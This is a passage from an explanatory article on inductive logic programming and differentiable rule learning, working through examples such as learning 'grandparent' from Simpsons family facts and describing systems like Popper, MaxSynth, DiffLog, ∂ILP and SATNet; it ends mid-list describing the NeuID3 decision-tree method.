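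*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) uses four people to illustrate how a system tests candidate rules. Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Only Alice is happy. The rule that lego builders are happy is inconsistent because it makes Bob happy. The rule that estate agents who enjoy lego are happy is incomplete because it leaves out Alice. The rule that lego builders who enjoy lego are happy is both consistent and complete.

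The two conditions do not ensure that a hypothesis will be useful for new cases. A list of the positive examples, written as facts, satisfies both conditions but predicts nothing else. Most systems therefore prefer short hypotheses and restrict the form of rules. Many allow variables but not constants in rules, so a rule cannot mention Alice by name.

### Searching for "grandparent"

The grandparent task that ProbFoil faced, taken from Marra and colleagues, is small enough to work through in full. The background knowledge is six facts about the family in *The Simpsons*:

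`father(abe, homer)`, `father(homer, lisa)`, `father(homer, bart)`

`mother(jacqueline, marge)`, `mother(marge, lisa)`, `mother(marge, bart)`

The positive examples pair Abe and Jacqueline with each of their grandchildren, Lisa and Bart. Marra and colleagues list no negative examples. Six people make 36 ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves, so if every pair not listed counts as false, four pairs are true and 32 are false.

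Top-down refinement, which ProbFoil also uses, narrows the rule without conditions step by step. These are some of the rules it meets:

| Conditions for grandparent(X, Y) | True pairs covered | False pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 32 |
| mother(X, Y) | 0 | 3 |
| mother(X, Z) | 2 | 10 |
| mother(X, Z), father(Z, Y) | 0 | 0 |
| mother(X, Z), mother(Z, Y) | 2 | 0 |

The rule with mother(X, Y) covers no true pair. An extra condition can only remove pairs, so the learner can drop this rule and every extension of it. The rule with mother(X, Z) makes every mother the grandparent of everybody, which is mostly wrong, but it covers Jacqueline's two pairs. Adding mother(Z, Y) removes all ten false pairs.

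A learner that keeps only the best-scoring rule at each step can miss this path. Aleph, a well-known older ILP system, by default scores a rule as the number of true examples it covers minus the number of false ones. The dead end mother(X, Y) scores −3, while the useful step mother(X, Z) scores −8. Some systems deal with this by looking ahead, trying several conditions at once, which makes the search longer.

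The same steps with father in place of mother then cover Abe's two pairs and no false ones. The hypothesis is now:

`grandparent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Z), mother(Z, Y)`

`grandparent(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), father(Z, Y)`

These two rules cover all four positive examples and no negative ones, so they solve the task as stated. But they are wrong about families in general, because they leave out a father's mother and a mother's father. The data contain neither, so no example counts against the hypothesis.

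Bottom-up systems start from the examples and search towards general rules. Golem, an early one, compares two examples, keeps what their descriptions share, and puts a variable wherever they differ. If one picture contains a circle and a triangle pointing down, and another contains only a triangle pointing down, Golem produces a rule about pictures that contain a triangle pointing down. Cropper and Dumančić write that such systems are typically very fast, but that they tend to produce needlessly long hypotheses and are poor at learning recursive rules, which refer to themselves.

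### Inventing "parent"

A correct definition of grandparent from mother and father alone needs four rules, one for each combination. If each head and each condition counts as one literal, that makes 12 literals. A learner that can introduce a predicate of its own needs only three rules and 7 literals:

`grandparent(X, Y) :- inv(X, Z), inv(Z, Y)`

`inv(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y)`

`inv(X, Y) :- father(X, Y)`

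The name `inv` is arbitrary, but a reader will recognise the predicate as "parent". *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) defines an invented predicate as one that appears in the hypothesis but in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. By the paper's definition, invention is useful if some solution with an invented predicate is smaller than any solution without one.

Invention does not help on the four original examples. The two rules found above have 6 literals, so a learner that prefers short hypotheses will choose them over the better definition, which uses `inv` and has 7. Adding a father's mother as an example means the definition without `inv` needs a third rule of the same kind, which brings it to 9 literals, so the learner will choose the one with `inv`. That definition also correctly covers a mother's father, although none of the examples includes one.

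Predicate invention is hard to automate because the learner has to decide when to introduce a predicate, how many arguments to give it and whether it is worth keeping. Some systems leave part of this to the user, who declares in advance, for example, that a predicate with two arguments of type "person" may exist. Cropper and Dumančić say that this rather defeats the purpose of automating it.

### Learning from failed hypotheses

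Popper is a widely used ILP system that learns from every hypothesis it rejects. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by refuting theories. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) describes its three-step loop. In the generate step, an ASP solver proposes a hypothesis that satisfies the constraints collected so far, trying small hypotheses first. In the test step, the logic language Prolog checks the hypothesis against the examples. If it fails, Popper uses the failure in the constrain step to add constraints that exclude a family of related hypotheses.

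The families of search methods follow from two facts about rules. Adding a condition to a rule never makes it cover more examples, and adding a rule to a hypothesis never makes the hypothesis cover fewer. If a hypothesis covers a negative example, it is too general, and so is every more general hypothesis. If it misses a positive example, it is too specific, and so is every more specific one.

Cropper and Morel show this with a program that should find the last letter of a word. The positive examples are that "laura" ends in a and "penelope" in e. The negative examples are that "emma" ends in m and "james" in e. The available predicates include head (the first element of a list), tail (the list without its first element) and reverse, and the space holds just eight hypotheses. Popper begins with this one:

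`last(A, B) :- head(A, B)`

It returns the first letter, which is wrong for both "laura" and "penelope", so the hypothesis is too specific. Two of the other seven add conditions to the same rule, and Popper excludes both without testing them. The next attempt is:

`last(A, B) :- tail(A, C), head(C, B)`

This returns the second letter, which happens to be correct for both positive examples. But it also gives m for "emma", so the hypothesis is too general. Popper excludes it, along with two other hypotheses that combine the same rule with another one. The third hypothesis tested reverses the word and takes its first letter. It passes, so Popper has covered a space of eight hypotheses with three tests.

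Popper finds the related hypotheses by comparing the text of rules. One rule subsumes another if some replacement of its variables makes all its literals appear in the other. For instance, `f(A, B) :- head(A, B)` subsumes `f(X, Y) :- head(X, Y), odd(Y)`, with X for A and Y for B, so the shorter rule is more general. Subsumption misses some cases in which one rule entails another, but a program can always check for it, which is not true of entailment. Cropper and Morel prove that excluding generalisations and specialisations in this way never removes a solution, and Popper returns a smallest solution in its search space.

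A rule that misses some positive examples can still be useful, since another rule may cover the rest. *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) describes a fourth step in current versions of Popper that combines such rules. Popper saves every hypothesis that covers at least one positive example and no negative ones. A solver then looks for the smallest combination of saved hypotheses that covers all the positive examples. In the grandparent task, Popper would save the mother's-mother rule and the father's-father rule separately and then join them. *Learning Big Logical Rules by Joining Small Rules* applies a similar idea within single rules to learn rules with more than 100 literals.

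Two recent papers show how Popper is used. *HyDI* (2026) combines it with deep learning to classify chemicals in the ChEBI ontology, and cites its tolerance of noise and ability to handle large domains as reasons for choosing it. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses it to learn a table of how relations combine (for example, a father's mother is a grandmother), then uses the table to check a language model's reasoning steps.

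### How large the space is, and how people shrink it

Real tasks have far more than eight hypotheses. Suppose the background knowledge has ten predicates with two arguments each, and a rule may use five variables. Each argument can be any of the five variables, so a predicate gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible conditions, and ten predicates give 250. The number of ways to choose four of them as the body of a rule is

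(250 × 249 × 248 × 247) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 158,882,750

A hypothesis with two such rules can take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ forms. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 400 years. Many are duplicates, such as the same rule with its variables renamed, but removing them still leaves a very large number.

A language bias reduces the space before the search begins. One form is the metarule, a rule in which even the predicates are variables. The "chain" metarule is:

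`P(A, B) :- Q(A, C), R(C, B)`

The learner only has to choose predicates for Q and R, since it is learning P. With ten predicates to choose from, there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible rules. All four grandparent rules have this form, and so does the rule that reverses a word and takes its head. A metarule can also force the learner to invent a predicate. Dropping the first three elements of a list takes three uses of tail, but one chain rule has room for only two. Metagol, a system built around metarules, invents a predicate that drops two elements and chains it with one more tail.

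Another form, the mode declaration, specifies which predicates may appear in a rule, how often, and with what types of argument. For example, a person has at most two parents, so a user can tell the learner to consider no more than two solutions for parent. Popper requires only that the user name the predicates that may appear in the head and in the body, though the user can add further constraints.

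Any of these restrictions can exclude the correct rule. The rule from *LogiCity* that a car stops if an ambulance is close to it has one variable in its head, and the chain metarule has two, so a learner with only the chain metarule could not find the ambulance rule from any number of traffic scenes. Leaving out a predicate has the same effect. Without tail, Popper could not have found the recursive version of last shown below. Supplying too many predicates is also a mistake, because it enlarges the search. Adding ten irrelevant predicates to the ten above would double the possible conditions to 500 and multiply the number of four-condition bodies by about 16, to 2.6 billion.

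If the bias is too loose, the search usually runs out of time, which is at least visible. A bias that is too tight is harder to notice, because the search may finish quickly and return a rule that fits the examples but is wrong. If Popper finds no solution, that proves only that none exists in the space it was given. Cropper and Dumančić count the trade-off between loose and tight bias among the main obstacles to wider use of ILP, and Rader and Russo list the need for heavy restriction as a weakness of neuro-symbolic systems based on answer set programming.

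Some of the reduction requires no human guesswork. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes a program that removes useless rules before Popper starts, such as one that requires a number to be both even and odd. On one task it cut the time from 1,087 seconds to 46, though on several others Popper reached the one-hour limit with or without it. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) uses a language model instead of an expert to write the bias.

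### Rules that refer to themselves

A recursive rule uses its own head predicate in its body. Suppose the task is to learn which points of a network can be reached from which others, given the direct links. Without recursion, a learner needs a separate rule for each distance, and four rules with 14 literals in total cover only routes of up to four links. With recursion, two rules and 5 literals cover routes of any length:

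`reachable(X, Y) :- link(X, Y)`

`reachable(X, Y) :- link(X, Z), reachable(Z, Y)`

The last letter of a word can be defined similarly, without reverse. If the word's tail is empty, the last letter is the word's head. Otherwise, it is the last letter of the tail. These rules work for lists of any length, even if the learner was given only a handful of short ones.

Recursion is hard for learners that build a hypothesis one rule at a time. The second reachable rule covers nothing without the first, so a learner that scores it alone has no basis for keeping it. Many such systems can learn recursive programs only if the examples include both the simple case and the case that builds on it. Popper avoids this problem by testing whole hypotheses, and it excludes beforehand any recursive hypothesis that has no simple case where the recursion can stop.

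Recursion also interferes with the step that combines saved hypotheses. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, give an example with lists of numbers. One hypothesis accepts any list that begins with 1. Another accepts any list that begins with 0 and, recursively, any list whose tail it accepts. Neither accepts [3, 1] alone, but together they do, because the tail [1] begins with 1. The solver therefore cannot calculate what a combination covers by adding up what its parts cover, so Popper leaves recursive hypotheses out of that step and finds them only by generating them whole.

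The language bias has to allow recursion as well. A metarule-based learner with no recursive metarule cannot learn the general definition of `last`, even if it has every predicate it needs. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) uses no special template for recursion. Its learner considers only facts and rules with exactly two conditions, written with three variables. Either condition may use the predicate being learned, so the same search covers recursive and non-recursive programs.

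### Wrong labels

The formal definition of the ILP task does not allow for mislabelled examples. If somebody mislabels Homer as Marge's grandparent, no sensible rule is complete. Older systems such as Aleph tolerate noise by accepting rules that cover many positive examples and few negative ones, but they handle recursion poorly and do not invent predicates. The first version of Popper could learn recursive rules but could not handle noise.

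MaxSynth, the system of Hocquette and colleagues, extends Popper to noisy data. It replaces the two strict conditions with a cost to minimise:

cost = number of literals + false positives + false negatives

A false positive is a negative example that the hypothesis covers, and a false negative is a positive example that it misses. Under the minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis gives the shortest description of the data, including any exceptions. A rule shortens the description only if it accounts for more examples than it has literals, so MaxSynth will not add a four-literal rule to explain one mislabeled example.

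The same arithmetic can prevent it from learning anything from small data. The two grandparent rules have 6 literals and make no errors, for a total of 6. The mother's-mother rule alone has 3 literals and misses Abe's 2 pairs, for a total of 5. An empty hypothesis has no literals and misses 4 positive examples, for a total of 4, the lowest of the three.

Noise also weakens the pruning. A hypothesis that covers a negative example might still be the best available, so MaxSynth cannot discard every hypothesis more general than it. Instead, it discards hypotheses that are too long to beat the empty one. If a hypothesis covers some negative examples, any more general hypothesis will cover them too, and its length can outweigh any positive examples it gains. On one task, learning the rules of a game from records of play, the constraints cut the number of programs MaxSynth had to consider from 21,025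 to 136.

Hocquette and colleagues compared MaxSynth with Popper on 42 tasks, many with 10% or 20% of the training labels deliberately changed. MaxSynth was significantly more accurate on 25 and significantly less accurate on four. With 30% wrong labels in a rock-paper-scissors task, it kept over 90% accuracy, while Popper and Aleph fell below 55%. MaxSynth did worse on some clean data. On the noise-free version of one game task, Popper found a hypothesis with 11 literals that was 100% accurate on the test set. MaxSynth chose one with 5 literals and two errors, a lower total of 7, and was only 75% accurate.

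Hocquette and Cropper tested whether short hypotheses generalise better by comparing seven cost functions on over 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, running Popper until it found the best possible hypothesis for each cost function on each task. No function was consistently best. Minimising training errors and minimising description length performed best overall, though the latter did poorly with few positive examples. Preferring the smallest hypothesis improved accuracy on some tasks and reduced it on others. A preference for short rules is therefore a bias that helps when the true rules are short. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) instead lets the user state beforehand how much noise to expect.

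### Uncertain facts

MaxSynth allows for wrong labels but assumes that the background facts are correct. Facts that come from a neural network are uncertain, and the usual remedy is to treat every fact above a chosen probability threshold as true. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2025) gives the example of a satellite image in which a detector finds a vehicle with probability 0.33, a bridge with probability 0.68, and the vehicle on the bridge with probability 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 would discard the vehicle, so the system could not learn a rule about vehicles on bridges from this image.

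The Propper system keeps Popper's loop but replaces Prolog in the test step with Scallop, which can reason with the detector's probabilities. For this image, the hypothesis "a vehicle is on a bridge" gets a probability of 0.33 × 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.21. In a second image, the detector gives "on" a probability of 0, so the hypothesis also gets 0. Propper scores a hypothesis by the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels, a standard measure of how far predictions are from the truth. The score has no separate penalty for length, but each added condition multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so a longer rule scores worse unless the added condition removes false positives.

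Propper learned patterns from as few as eight examples and outperformed ordinary ILP and a graph neural network, which is designed for data about linked objects. But the constraints still need a yes or no for each example, so Propper tries 15 thresholds on the output probabilities and keeps the one that classifies the most training examples correctly. It also tolerates a set proportion of errors before it prunes. As a result, it can no longer guarantee the best hypothesis. Its detector is trained beforehand and does not change during the search, so Propper learns rules but not concepts.

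### Letting a network order the search

A neural network can also guide the search by estimating which candidates to try first. DeepCoder, which Matej Balog and colleagues presented in 2016, does this for short programs that transform lists of numbers. Its network uses a few pairs of inputs and outputs to estimate the probability that the program uses each function in the programming language. If every output is in ascending order, for example, a sorting function becomes more likely. To make training data, Balog and colleagues systematically listed programs in the language, removed redundant ones, and ran the rest on sampled inputs, so nobody had to label data by hand. An ordinary search program then tries the most likely functions first. It checks every candidate against the examples, so a bad estimate can slow the search but can't make it accept a program that fails them. The network's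 estimates made the search about ten times as fast.

If a network could pick out the three most relevant of the ten predicates, the space of 159 million rule bodies would shrink to about 1.2 million four-condition bodies built from 75 conditions, some 130 times fewer. A person who supplied only those three predicates would get the same reduction, but the search could never find a correct rule that needed a fourth. A search that uses the network's estimates only to set the order can go on to the other seven predicates when the first three fail. The network needs training tasks that resemble the new one, or its estimates may be no better than chance.

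DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, adds something close to predicate invention. It alternates between solving tasks by network-guided search and adding fragments that its solutions share to its language as new functions. It also trains its network on the tasks it has solved and on new ones it generates by running random programs. Cropper and Dumančić describe an earlier ILP experiment in which Metagol received 17 string-editing tasks, solved the easy ones first, and added the resulting programs, including their invented predicates, to its background knowledge for the harder ones. It did substantially better than when it learned each task separately. Each addition makes later programs shorter but gives the search more conditions to consider, and in DreamCoder the network's estimates help keep the growing library searchable.

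## How can a system learn rules by gradient descent?

A learner like Popper tries hypotheses one at a time, and its design is mostly aimed at avoiding useless ones. Gradient descent can replace this search if rules can be chosen by degree. Someone lists candidate rules in advance, and the system gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. It then reasons with all the rules at once, and a conclusion gets a high value if the rules behind it have high weights. This value changes smoothly with the weights, so training can raise the weights of rules that lead to positive examples and lower the weights of rules that lead to negative ones. The rules that end up with high weights form the learned program. Marra and colleagues call this approach structure learning via parameter learning and consider it the most prominent way of learning rules in neuro-symbolic AI.

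### Training three weights by hand

Si, Raghothaman and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Datalog Programs Using Numerical Relaxation*, introduced DiffLog, a version of the logic language Datalog in which every rule carries a weight. Suppose a graph has a link from a to b and another from b to c, and the task is to learn which points are connected. There are three candidates, with weights p₁, p₂ and p₃:

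`connected(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y)`

`connected(X, Y) :- edge(X, Z), connected(Z, Y)`

`connected(X, Y) :- edge(Y, X)`

The direct rule and the recursive rule are correct. The backwards rule, with weight p₃, is wrong because it follows links in the wrong direction. The positive examples are connected(a, b) and connected(a, c), and the negative example is connected(b, a).

In DiffLog, the value of a proof is the product of the weights of the rules it uses, and the value of a conclusion is that of its best proof. The direct rule proves connected(a, b), which therefore has the value p₁. Proving connected(a, c) takes the recursive rule and the direct rule, so its value is p₁ × p₂. Only the backwards rule proves connected(b, a), with value p₃. The positive examples should have the value 1 and the negative example 0, so the simplest loss adds up the differences:

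loss = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁p₂) + p₃

If all three weights start at 0.5, the loss is 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75. The gradient is −1 − p₂ = −1.5 for p₁, −p₁ = −0.5 for p₂, and 1 for p₃. In this example, each step subtracts 0.2 times the gradient from each weight and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

| | p₁ (direct) | p₂ (recursive) | p₃ (backwards) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
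| After 1 step | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.02 |
| After 2 steps | 1 | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| After 4 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The direct rule's weight increases most at first because both positive examples depend on that rule. The gradient for the recursive rule is −p₁, so the recursive rule gets a training signal only if the direct rule has some weight. Training then increases both weights together, which avoids the difficulty with recursion that systems have when they learn one rule at a time.

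The loss above is a simplification that Marra and colleagues use. DiffLog squares each difference, which makes the starting loss 1.06. It then uses Newton's root-finding method, which divides the loss by the squared length of the gradient to get the step size. In the example, the step size is 0.23, and one step cuts the loss to 0.24.

DiffLog can stop before the weights reach 0 or 1. After each step, it lists the rules in the best proofs of the positive examples and the rules in the best proofs of the negative ones. If the two lists have no rule in common, it tests the first list as an ordinary program. In the example, the first list contains the direct and recursive rules and the second contains only the backwards rule, so DiffLog would return the correct program after one step.

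### Local optima in place of search

Si and colleagues prove that choosing a correct set of rules from a list of candidates is NP-hard. The problem is still hard when the rules have weights, and the difficulty then appears as local optima, points where no small change to the weights reduces the loss although a much better solution exists elsewhere.

A local optimum can arise with only two rules. Suppose the candidates are the direct rule, with weight 0.3, and a rule that connects every point to every other, with weight 0.6. The positive example is connected(a, b) and the negative example is connected(b, a). The best proof of connected(a, b) uses the second rule, so the direct rule gets no gradient. The second rule also proves connected(b, a), so its weight w contributes (1 − w)² + w² to the squared loss, which is lowest at w = 0.5. Gradient descent with small steps would settle there with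 a loss of 0.5, although a weight of 1 for the direct rule and 0 for the other would give a loss of 0.

To escape such points, DiffLog makes random jumps every 30 iterations using simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse position. It also runs 32 processes in parallel from different random starting weights. On ten program-analysis tasks, four of the 320 runs failed to finish within an hour. Without the jumps, 125 failed, and with jumps but no gradients, 217 did.

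Si and colleagues compared DiffLog with ALPS, a search-based system, on 34 tasks with up to 1,267 candidate rules. DiffLog was faster on 19 of the 20 tasks that remained after excluding 13 that both solved within a second and one that neither solved. On a task that needed ten rules, DiffLog took one second and ALPS took 2,836. The exception was a database query for which many programs derive all the positive examples and a few negative ones. DiffLog took 875 seconds on that query and ALPS took 11. The DiffLog times are for the fastest of its 32 processes, which favours it somewhat, but its median run was also faster than ALPS on six of the ten program-analysis tasks.

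Taking only the best proof also keeps inference fast. Computing exact probabilities, as in DeepProbLog, would require weighted model counting at every step. The sum of the values of all proofs might not converge, since a rule such as "X is connected to Y if Y is connected to X" creates infinitely many proofs of the same conclusion.

### Differentiable ILP

Differentiable ILP (∂ILP) came before DiffLog and generates candidate rules from templates. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind describe it in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. A template specifies how many variables a rule may have beyond those in its head, and whether its body may use predicates that the system is still learning. To learn the predicate `connected` on a graph with links from a to b, b to c and c to d, a person might write two templates. One allows no extra variable and only the given predicate,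 `edge`. The other allows one extra variable and requires `connected` in the body.

∂ILP then generates every rule that fits the templates. To limit the number, it gives every rule exactly two conditions, allows no constants and no predicates with more than two arguments, and drops rules that are duplicates or circular. The first template produces 8 rules and the second 58. The direct rule is among the 8, with its one condition written twice, and the recursive rule is among the 58. ∂ILP assumes that each learned predicate has exactly two rules, one from each template, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 possible definitions of connected. It gives each pair of rules a weight, and a softmax turns the weights into probabilities.

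For inference, ∂ILP uses forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and repeatedly applies the rules to derive more. Every possible fact has a value between 0 and 1. In each step, ∂ILP does the following:

1. It applies every rule to the current values. It multiplies the values of the two conditions and, if the rule has an extra variable, keeps the best result over all the objects that variable could stand for.
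2. For each pair of rules, it takes the higher of the two results.
3. It averages the results of all the pairs, weighted by their probabilities.
4. It combines the average y with the old value x as x + y − xy.

Suppose the correct pair has probability 0.5, and the other pairs derive none of the conclusions below. The values then develop as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
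| connected(a, b) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| connected(a, c) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| connected(a, d) | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

In step 2, the recursive rule combines edge(a, b), which has the value 1, with connected(b, c), which has the value 0.5 after step 1. Multiplying the result by the pair's probability gives 0.25. The loss compares the final values with the labels, and its gradient passes back through all three steps to the 464 weights.

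In the table, the value of connected(a, b) rises from 0.5 to 0.875 only because ∂ILP derives the same conclusion three times and counts each derivation as new evidence. Keeping the higher of the old and new values would avoid this distortion, but Evans and Grefenstette found that it weakened the gradients. On one task, learning which numbers are even using a predicate for odd numbers, all 200 runs succeeded with the combination formula, but only 34% succeeded with the maximum.

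#### Memory

∂ILP stores the value of every possible fact for every pair of rules at every step, plus intermediate results for every value of the extra variable. That comes to about 276,000 numbers for the four-point graph. With 100 points and the same templates, it would be about 2.8 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each, because the largest part grows with the cube of the number of objects. A single predicate with three arguments would add a million possible facts for 100 objects, so ∂ILP excludes such predicates. Evans and Grefenstette tested it only on problems with small training sets.

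Giving each rule its own weight would take 66 weights here instead of 464. Evans and Grefenstette tried this first, but the model could not escape local optima on the harder tasks. When two rules with separate weights define the same predicate, the model has to merge their conclusions by taking the maximum, which discards the lower value.

#### What it learned

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks about numbers, lists, families and graphs. It solved all 20, while Metagol, the search-based system built around metarules, solved 17 and fell into infinite loops on the others. They caution that the comparison is not direct because the two systems need different kinds of template.

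Whether a run succeeds depends on its random starting weights. ∂ILP solved eleven of the tasks in all 200 runs, but it solved the hardest, learning which numbers are divisible by 3, in only 10%. For that task it was given only zero, the relation between each number and the next, and labels for the numbers 0 to 6. In a successful run, it invents a predicate for "two more than" and another for "three more than", and writes a recursive rule that works for numbers of any size. Evans and Grefenstette write that ∂ILP is "doomed to generalise", because it has no way to express a rule about a particular number. They therefore suggest running it many times, perhaps 100, and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. With a 10% success rate, the chance that all 100 runs fail is about 1 in 38,000, but this takes 100 times as much computation as a single run.

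Because ∂ILP minimises a loss instead of enforcing strict conditions, it tolerates some mislabelled examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, its mean squared error on test data stayed below 0.01 on five of six tasks. With 20% wrong, the error was below 0.02 on three tasks and as high as 0.17 on another. If every label is wrong, the task becomes easy again, and a system meant to learn "even" learns a clean rule for "odd".

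∂ILP can also work with uncertain facts. In one experiment, a digit classifier trained beforehand supplied the probabilities of digits in pairs of images, and ∂ILP learned rules for deciding whether the left digit is less than the right one. It still did well when Evans and Grefenstette withheld 70% of the possible number pairs from training. An ordinary network that had seen that 2 is less than 3 and 3 is less than 4 had no basis for comparing 2 with 4 if that pair was missing. Training the classifier at the same time as the rules is much harder, and in most of these experiments the classifier stayed fixed.

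### Doing without a list of rules

Evans and Grefenstette consider the need for templates the main weakness of rule learners, including their own. Instead of writing templates by hand, they tried generating them automatically, starting with the simplest, and running each on a large cluster of machines. This replaced a person's work with a huge amount of computation. Other researchers have changed what the weights apply to, so that whole rules don't have to be generated in advance.

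Neural LP, which Fan Yang, Zhilin Yang and William Cohen presented in 2017, gives weights to the steps of a chain. *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (De Raedt, Dumančić and colleagues, 2020) describes it as representing predicates as tables over all objects and rules as products of those tables. In the *Simpsons* family, the table for mother has a row and a column for each person, with a 1 where the row's person is the mother of the column's. Multiplying this table by itself gives a table with a 1 where the row's person is the maternal grandmother of the column's. Neural LP multiplies weighted mixtures of tables instead of single tables, and a network learns the weights.

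Suppose one such chain must learn grandparent from the four examples in the earlier section, two with a mother's mother and two with a father's father. If training maximises the logarithm of the scores, it settles on weights of 0.5 for mother and 0.5 for father in both steps. All four combinations then get a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, including father's mother and mother's father, which no example contains. The mixture behaves like "parent", the predicate that a search-based learner would have to invent. The drawback is that the rules are limited in form. Si and colleagues note that methods built on multiplying tables handle only predicates with two arguments.

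Hierarchical rule induction (HRI), by Claire Glanois and colleagues (2022), uses a fixed set of general metarules that people do not have to rewrite for each task. It arranges them in layers, and predicates invented in one layer can appear in the rules of the next. Each predicate and each open place in a metarule has a vector, a list of numbers. The more similar the two vectors are, the more strongly the predicate fills the place. Training adjusts the vectors, adds noise to avoid local optima, and penalises several predicates sharing a place, so that each rule ends up readable.

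*Neural Theorem Provers*, a related family, also match predicates by the similarity of their vectors. From the fact that Ann is Bob's mother and an open rule r1(X, Y) :- r2(Y, X), such a system can learn that r1 resembles "child" and r2 resembles "mother". Marra and colleagues use this example to show how a system can learn a new rule without choosing it from a list. Si and colleagues point out that the network can grow exponentially with the depth of the proofs or the number of templates, so in practice users keep both small.

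Two other systems drop templates. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes dNL-ILP, a recurrent network that learns the rules directly. *ANDRE* (2026) presents a system that learns, for each possible condition, the probabilities that a rule includes it, includes its negation, or leaves it out. With the 250 possible conditions of the earlier example, one rule would need about 750 probabilities, whereas a list of every four-condition body would have 159 million entries. But a rule built this way might be meaningless, for example if a variable in the head appears nowhere in the body. ANDRE therefore adds training penalties that favour valid, connected rules and clear yes-or-no choices.

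### Rules that stay in the weights

All the systems above aim to produce rules that a person can read. Neural Logic Machines, by Honghua Dong and colleagues (2019), give that up. Their layers copy the operations of logic but leave the content of the rules to small neural networks. The ambulance rule shows how this works:

1. The machine starts with a table of which pairs of objects are close and a list of which objects are ambulances.
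2. It expands the list into a table of pairs, so that each pair (X, Y) also records whether Y is an ambulance.
3. A small network looks at each pair and can learn to output 1 only if X and Y are close and Y is an ambulance.
4. For each X, the machine takes the highest output over all Y. This corresponds to "there is at least one Y".

The same network handles every pair, so the machine works with any number of objects, which is one of the main advantages of rules. Dong and colleagues trained it on short arrays and found that it could sort longer ones. However, the number of objects in a table still limits the size of the problem it can handle.

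SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, learns constraints instead of if-then rules. It builds on maximum satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that as many of a set of clauses as possible are satisfied. SATNet replaces true and false with vectors, solves the resulting continuous problem, and passes gradients back through the solution to a table of numbers that represents the clauses. It represents a Sudoku puzzle with 729 yes-or-no variables, one for each of the nine possible digits in each of the 81 cells. Trained on puzzles and their solutions, without being given the rules, SATNet solved 98.3% of new puzzles. Its table of numbers contains no readable statement such as "each row contains each digit once".

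Wang and colleagues also tried visual Sudoku, in which MNIST images replace the printed digits. A network read the images, SATNet solved the puzzle, and the combined system got 63.2% of new puzzles completely right. It seemed to have learned both the digits and the rules of Sudoku from solved puzzles alone.

Oscar Chang and colleagues found in 2020 that the training data had revealed which digit each image showed. The loss compared all 81 cells with the solution, including the cells given as images. For those cells, SATNet passed the network's prediction straight to the output, so the loss in effect gave the network a label for every image. When Chang and colleagues removed these labels, accuracy fell to 0%. SATNet could learn the constraints when given symbols, but it could not learn which symbol each image represented.

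Sever Topan, David Rolnick and Xujie Si proposed a repair in 2021. They grouped the digit images into clusters without using any labels, then used the puzzles to determine which digit each cluster represented. SATNet regained its earlier accuracy without the leaked labels. They also added a second pass to proofread the solution, which improved accuracy further. The repair relies on digit images falling into clear groups, which is easy for MNIST but would be harder for objects whose appearance varies more.

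### Rules that never quite disappear

Even when a system keeps its rules explicit, training may leave many of them partly in use, because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Marra and colleagues warn that the combined effect of many irrelevant rules can be substantial. In the connected example, if each of the 463 wrong pairs keeps a probability of only 0.0005, together they account for 23% of the total.

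∂ILP extracts its program by keeping every rule with a probability above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette describe as arbitrary. That would remove all 463 wrong pairs, but the resulting program is not quite the one that made the predictions during training. On clean data the two usually match, because a successful run puts all the probability on one pair. Noisy labels tend to leave the probabilities more spread out, so the rules a person reads may behave differently from the weighted mixture used in training.

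DiffLog has a stronger guarantee, because Si and colleagues prove that a conclusion has a value above zero exactly when the rules with weights above zero derive it. So if the loss reaches zero, those rules derive every positive example and no negative ones.

Leftover weights can also be useful. In *XLOG*, a company's technical white paper, Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026) report an experiment on detecting meetings between ships from their position data. They had expected weighting a set of candidate rules to bring no improvement over choosing some of them, but it raised the F1 score by 0.065. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed events and false alarms. Where no clean rule fits the data, weights can express how far to trust each imperfect one. But readers then have to consider how dozens of weights interact, which is much harder than following a list of rules that either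 apply or do not.

### Choosing the structure step by step

*Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* describes a method that trains networks by gradient descent but makes discrete choices between rounds of training, which removes rejected candidates from the model. A decision tree classifies an example by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answers. Here, each question can test a plain fact, a network's prediction about an image, or a rule that uses such predictions. For example, a question might be whether the first of two playing cards has a lower rank than the second, where a network reads the ranks and a supplied rule compares them.

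The algorithm, NeuID3, begins with an empty tree and repeats these steps:

1. It trains the network in every candidate question on the examples that have reached the current point in the tree.
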